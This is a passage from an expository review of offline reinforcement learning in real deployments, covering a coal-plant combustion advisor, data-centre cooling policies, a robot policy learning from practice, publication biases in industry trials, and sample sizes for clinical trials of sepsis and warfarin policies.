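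The conservative element has two parts. The system discards simulated steps where small changes to the input strongly affect the simulator's prediction. Where the estimated density $p$ of a remaining step falls below a threshold $l$, it reduces the reward $r$ to

$$\frac{r}{1+\kappa\,(l-p)}.$$

With $\kappa = 5$, a density 0.2 below the threshold halves the reward.

Four Chinese plants installed the system, which showed operators its recommended settings next to the current ones and marked large differences in colour. The operators made the changes themselves. In six tests at two plants, each lasting one to two hours, the maximum rise in combustion efficiency ranged from 0.31 to 0.65 percentage points. The developers estimate that a 0.5-point gain at a 600-megawatt unit would save more than 4,000 tons of coal a year.

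These tests had no control group, and each reported gain is the largest increase over the starting value during the test. If efficiency fluctuated randomly with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, the highest of ten independent readings would on average be 0.31 points above the mean, which equals the smallest reported gain. Other measurements make a purely random explanation less likely, such as the drop in exhaust gas temperature from 136.7 to 128.1 °C in one test. But a test of an hour or two can't show whether the gain lasts when the coal, the weather or the operators change.

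### Data-centre cooling

Policies for data-centre cooling have had longer trials. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by staff of DeepMind, Google and the equipment supplier Trane, reports energy savings of about 9% and 13% at two sites. It lists evaluation, learning from offline data and staying within operating limits as the main difficulties. Meta's *Simulator based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) describes training a policy in a simulator, with historical sensor data, because learning in the real building might let it overheat.

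In *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) learned a cooling policy directly from the logs of two server rooms. The logs spanned 20 and 15 months, with about 180,000 and 140,000 records. Their coverage was narrow because they came from conventional controllers, which often left fan speeds almost constant for long periods. The learning method is based on TD3+BC, which includes a term that encourages the policy to imitate the logged actions. It also penalises actions for which a learned model of the room's physics makes inconsistent predictions when run forwards and backwards in time. Reducing the weight of the imitation term saved more energy, up to a point.

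The policy set fan speeds and water valves every five minutes without human approval. It first controlled only four of the 10 or 11 cooling units in each room, then six and finally all of them. To avoid sudden changes, the system averaged each output with the previous four. The table gives the electricity used by the cooling units as a percentage of that used by the servers.

| Period in 2024 | Control | Room A | Room B |
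|---|---|---|---|
| 5–6 May | Conventional | 4.3–4.4% | 6.0% |
| 7–9 May | Policy, four units | 3.6–3.7% | 5.2% |
| 23–29 September | Policy, six units | 3.6% | 5.1% |
| One to three days in autumn | Policy, all units | 3.4% | 4.9% |

The paper's headline figure is a saving of 14–21%. The comparison within one week in May supports 14–18%. The 20–21% figures come from comparing autumn with May, so the season may account for part of the difference. However, when the policy took over in autumn, the cooling units' consumption fell while the incoming water temperature and the pump speed stayed about the same. The percentages refer only to the air-cooling units in the server rooms, not to the chillers that supply them with cold water, so the saving is equivalent to about 1% of the servers' electricity.

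In the longest comparison, the policy ran four units for two weeks in June, and the conventional controllers ran them for the next two weeks. The policy used less energy at every level of server load. But because the controller changed only once, anything else that changed at the start of July could have affected the result. A switchback experiment, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* lists among the tools of production systems, reduces this problem by alternating many times between the two policies.

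The policy ran for about 2,000 hours without exceeding the temperature limit. To compare their method with others, Zhan and colleagues built a small test room with 22 servers, where failures were acceptable. There, CQL and an older method based on DDPG saved energy but let the air get too warm. CQL's penalty therefore doesn't ensure that the learned policy's actions are safe.

*Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a review, concludes that evidence from deployment has not kept up with the sophistication of the algorithms. It also notes that researchers rarely measure how much energy a more accurate prediction saves.

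### Robots that learn from stored experience

The robot policy $\pi^*_{0.6}$, developed by the robotics company Physical Intelligence as a successor to $\pi_{0.5}$, learns from its own successes and failures (Amin, Aniceto et al., 2025). Training starts with tens of thousands of hours of recorded demonstrations on many kinds of robot. A value network learns from recorded outcomes, without bootstrapping, to predict how many steps remain until a task succeeds. Each recorded action then gets a label for whether it improved the expected outcome by more than a threshold. The policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ learns to imitate all the actions, with the label as an additional input.

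During use, the robot gets the "improved" label $I$. In general, the resulting policy has the form

$$\hat\pi(a\mid s) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid I,s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}\right)^{\beta}.$$

Suppose 20% of the recorded actions in some state are good and always get the label, while a quarter of the others get it by mistake. The robot then chooses a good action 50% of the time with the default $\beta = 1$, and 80% of the time with $\beta = 2$. The method is conservative because it changes how often the policy uses recorded kinds of behaviour, without having to estimate the value of unrecorded actions.

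The developers then let the robots practise. People labelled each attempt as a success or a failure, and in some attempts an expert took over to correct mistakes, as in DAgger. Each round of training restarted from the original model to prevent gradual drift. The baseline below is the same model trained only on stored data, including demonstrations of the task.

| Task | Added experience | Result |
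|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | Two rounds of 300 attempts, no corrections | 50% more items per hour |
| Assembling boxes | Two rounds of 600 attempts, plus 360 with corrections | Fewer boxes per hour after round one, twice as many as at the start after round two |
| Folding varied laundry; making espresso | New attempts and corrections | More than twice the output, about half the failures |

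The results support collecting new data, because the policy trained on stored data alone performed worse in every task. They also show that a single round of new data can make performance worse before it gets better. Weighted cloning on the same data produced a much slower robot, which agrees with the simulated comparisons by Park and colleagues.

Amin and colleagues also report that the robot made espresso for 13 hours and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours. These demonstrations suggest some robustness to environment shift, but they did not include a comparison policy. The training depended on people to label results, correct mistakes and reset the scene.

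### Biases in the published evidence

The developers of these systems also ran the trials and reported the results. Employees of ByteDance and Physical Intelligence wrote about their own companies' products. The Chinese company JD Technology developed DeepThermal, and the cooling study had co-authors, funding and experimental support from Global Data Solutions. Industry experts approved the DeepThermal installations, but their approval is not an independent trial with a control group.

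Companies have little reason to publish failures. Suppose 40 teams each test a policy that makes no difference. At the usual 5% significance level, one team on average will find a significant improvement by chance. If only that team publishes, readers see its success and none of the other 39 results. ByteDance's null result and its reversal are valuable partly because such results are seldom published, but they appeared in a paper about a method that succeeded.

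The measured gain also depends on how human operators respond to a system's advice. For example, the advice might bring a gain of 1 in 90% of cases and a loss of 5 in the other 10%. If operators follow all of it, the average gain is 0.4. If experienced operators reject all the harmful advice, the trial measures a gain of 0.9, which would fall to 0.4 if the company then removed the operators. If operators instead ignore half of the advice at random, the measured gain is only 0.2. A trial of an advisory system like DeepThermal therefore needs to record which advice operators followed.

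A deployed policy can also change the data used to retrain it. DeepThermal's developers planned to retrain it every few months on new records, which would reflect its own recommendations. In the last test at ByteDance, IQL had the same settings as the earlier version but was trained on newer logs that MB-IQL had produced. Retraining can help a policy follow a changing environment, but a retrained policy's good results a year after release are not evidence that the original policy was robust.

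The measured gains also depend on the policy used for comparison. TD3+BC raised profit by 7.7% over DESCN and, on another version of Douyin, by 10.2% over a simple bandit method. These two older policies did not account for later offers. Replacing TD3+BC with IQL, which also plans ahead, brought no gain. Similarly, the conventional cooling controllers hardly adjusted to the server load, and the trials don't show how much of the saving a carefully retuned conventional controller could have achieved.

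### The demands of a clinical trial

A hospital could begin a prospective test of a sepsis or warfarin policy in shadow mode, where the system makes recommendations that doctors don't see. This would show whether the necessary measurements arrive in time and how often the policy disagrees with doctors. It would not show what happens to patients treated according to the policy, which requires a randomised trial.

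A trial that measures deaths has to be large. Suppose mortality is 16.4%, as in the AI Clinician's external records, and the policy would reduce it to 15%. The trial needs about 10,600 patients per group to have an 80% chance of detecting this reduction at the usual significance level. If the reduction is half as large because doctors follow the advice only part of the time, the trial needs about 43,000 per group. A trial with groups of 10 million, like ByteDance's, could detect far smaller effects.

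Doctors who treat patients in both groups may also start applying the advice to everyone, which would hide a real benefit. Assigning whole hospitals to one group or the other avoids this but requires still more patients, because patients in the same hospital tend to have similar outcomes. With 500 patients per hospital and a correlation of 0.01 between their outcomes, a trial requires about six times as many patients.

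Warfarin dosing is easier to study because every blood test provides information. If the percentage of time patients spend in the target range has a standard deviation of 20 points, about 250 patients per group are enough to detect a difference of 5 points. That is probably too few to show whether the policy also prevents strokes or serious bleeding.

A cautious first trial could follow the staged releases in industry by choosing at random between two doses that doctors consider equally reasonable, much as ByteDance varied its payments within a band. The trial would compare the dose the policy recommends with the alternative and add records where the old data has little overlap, without giving anyone a dose that their doctor thinks is wrong.
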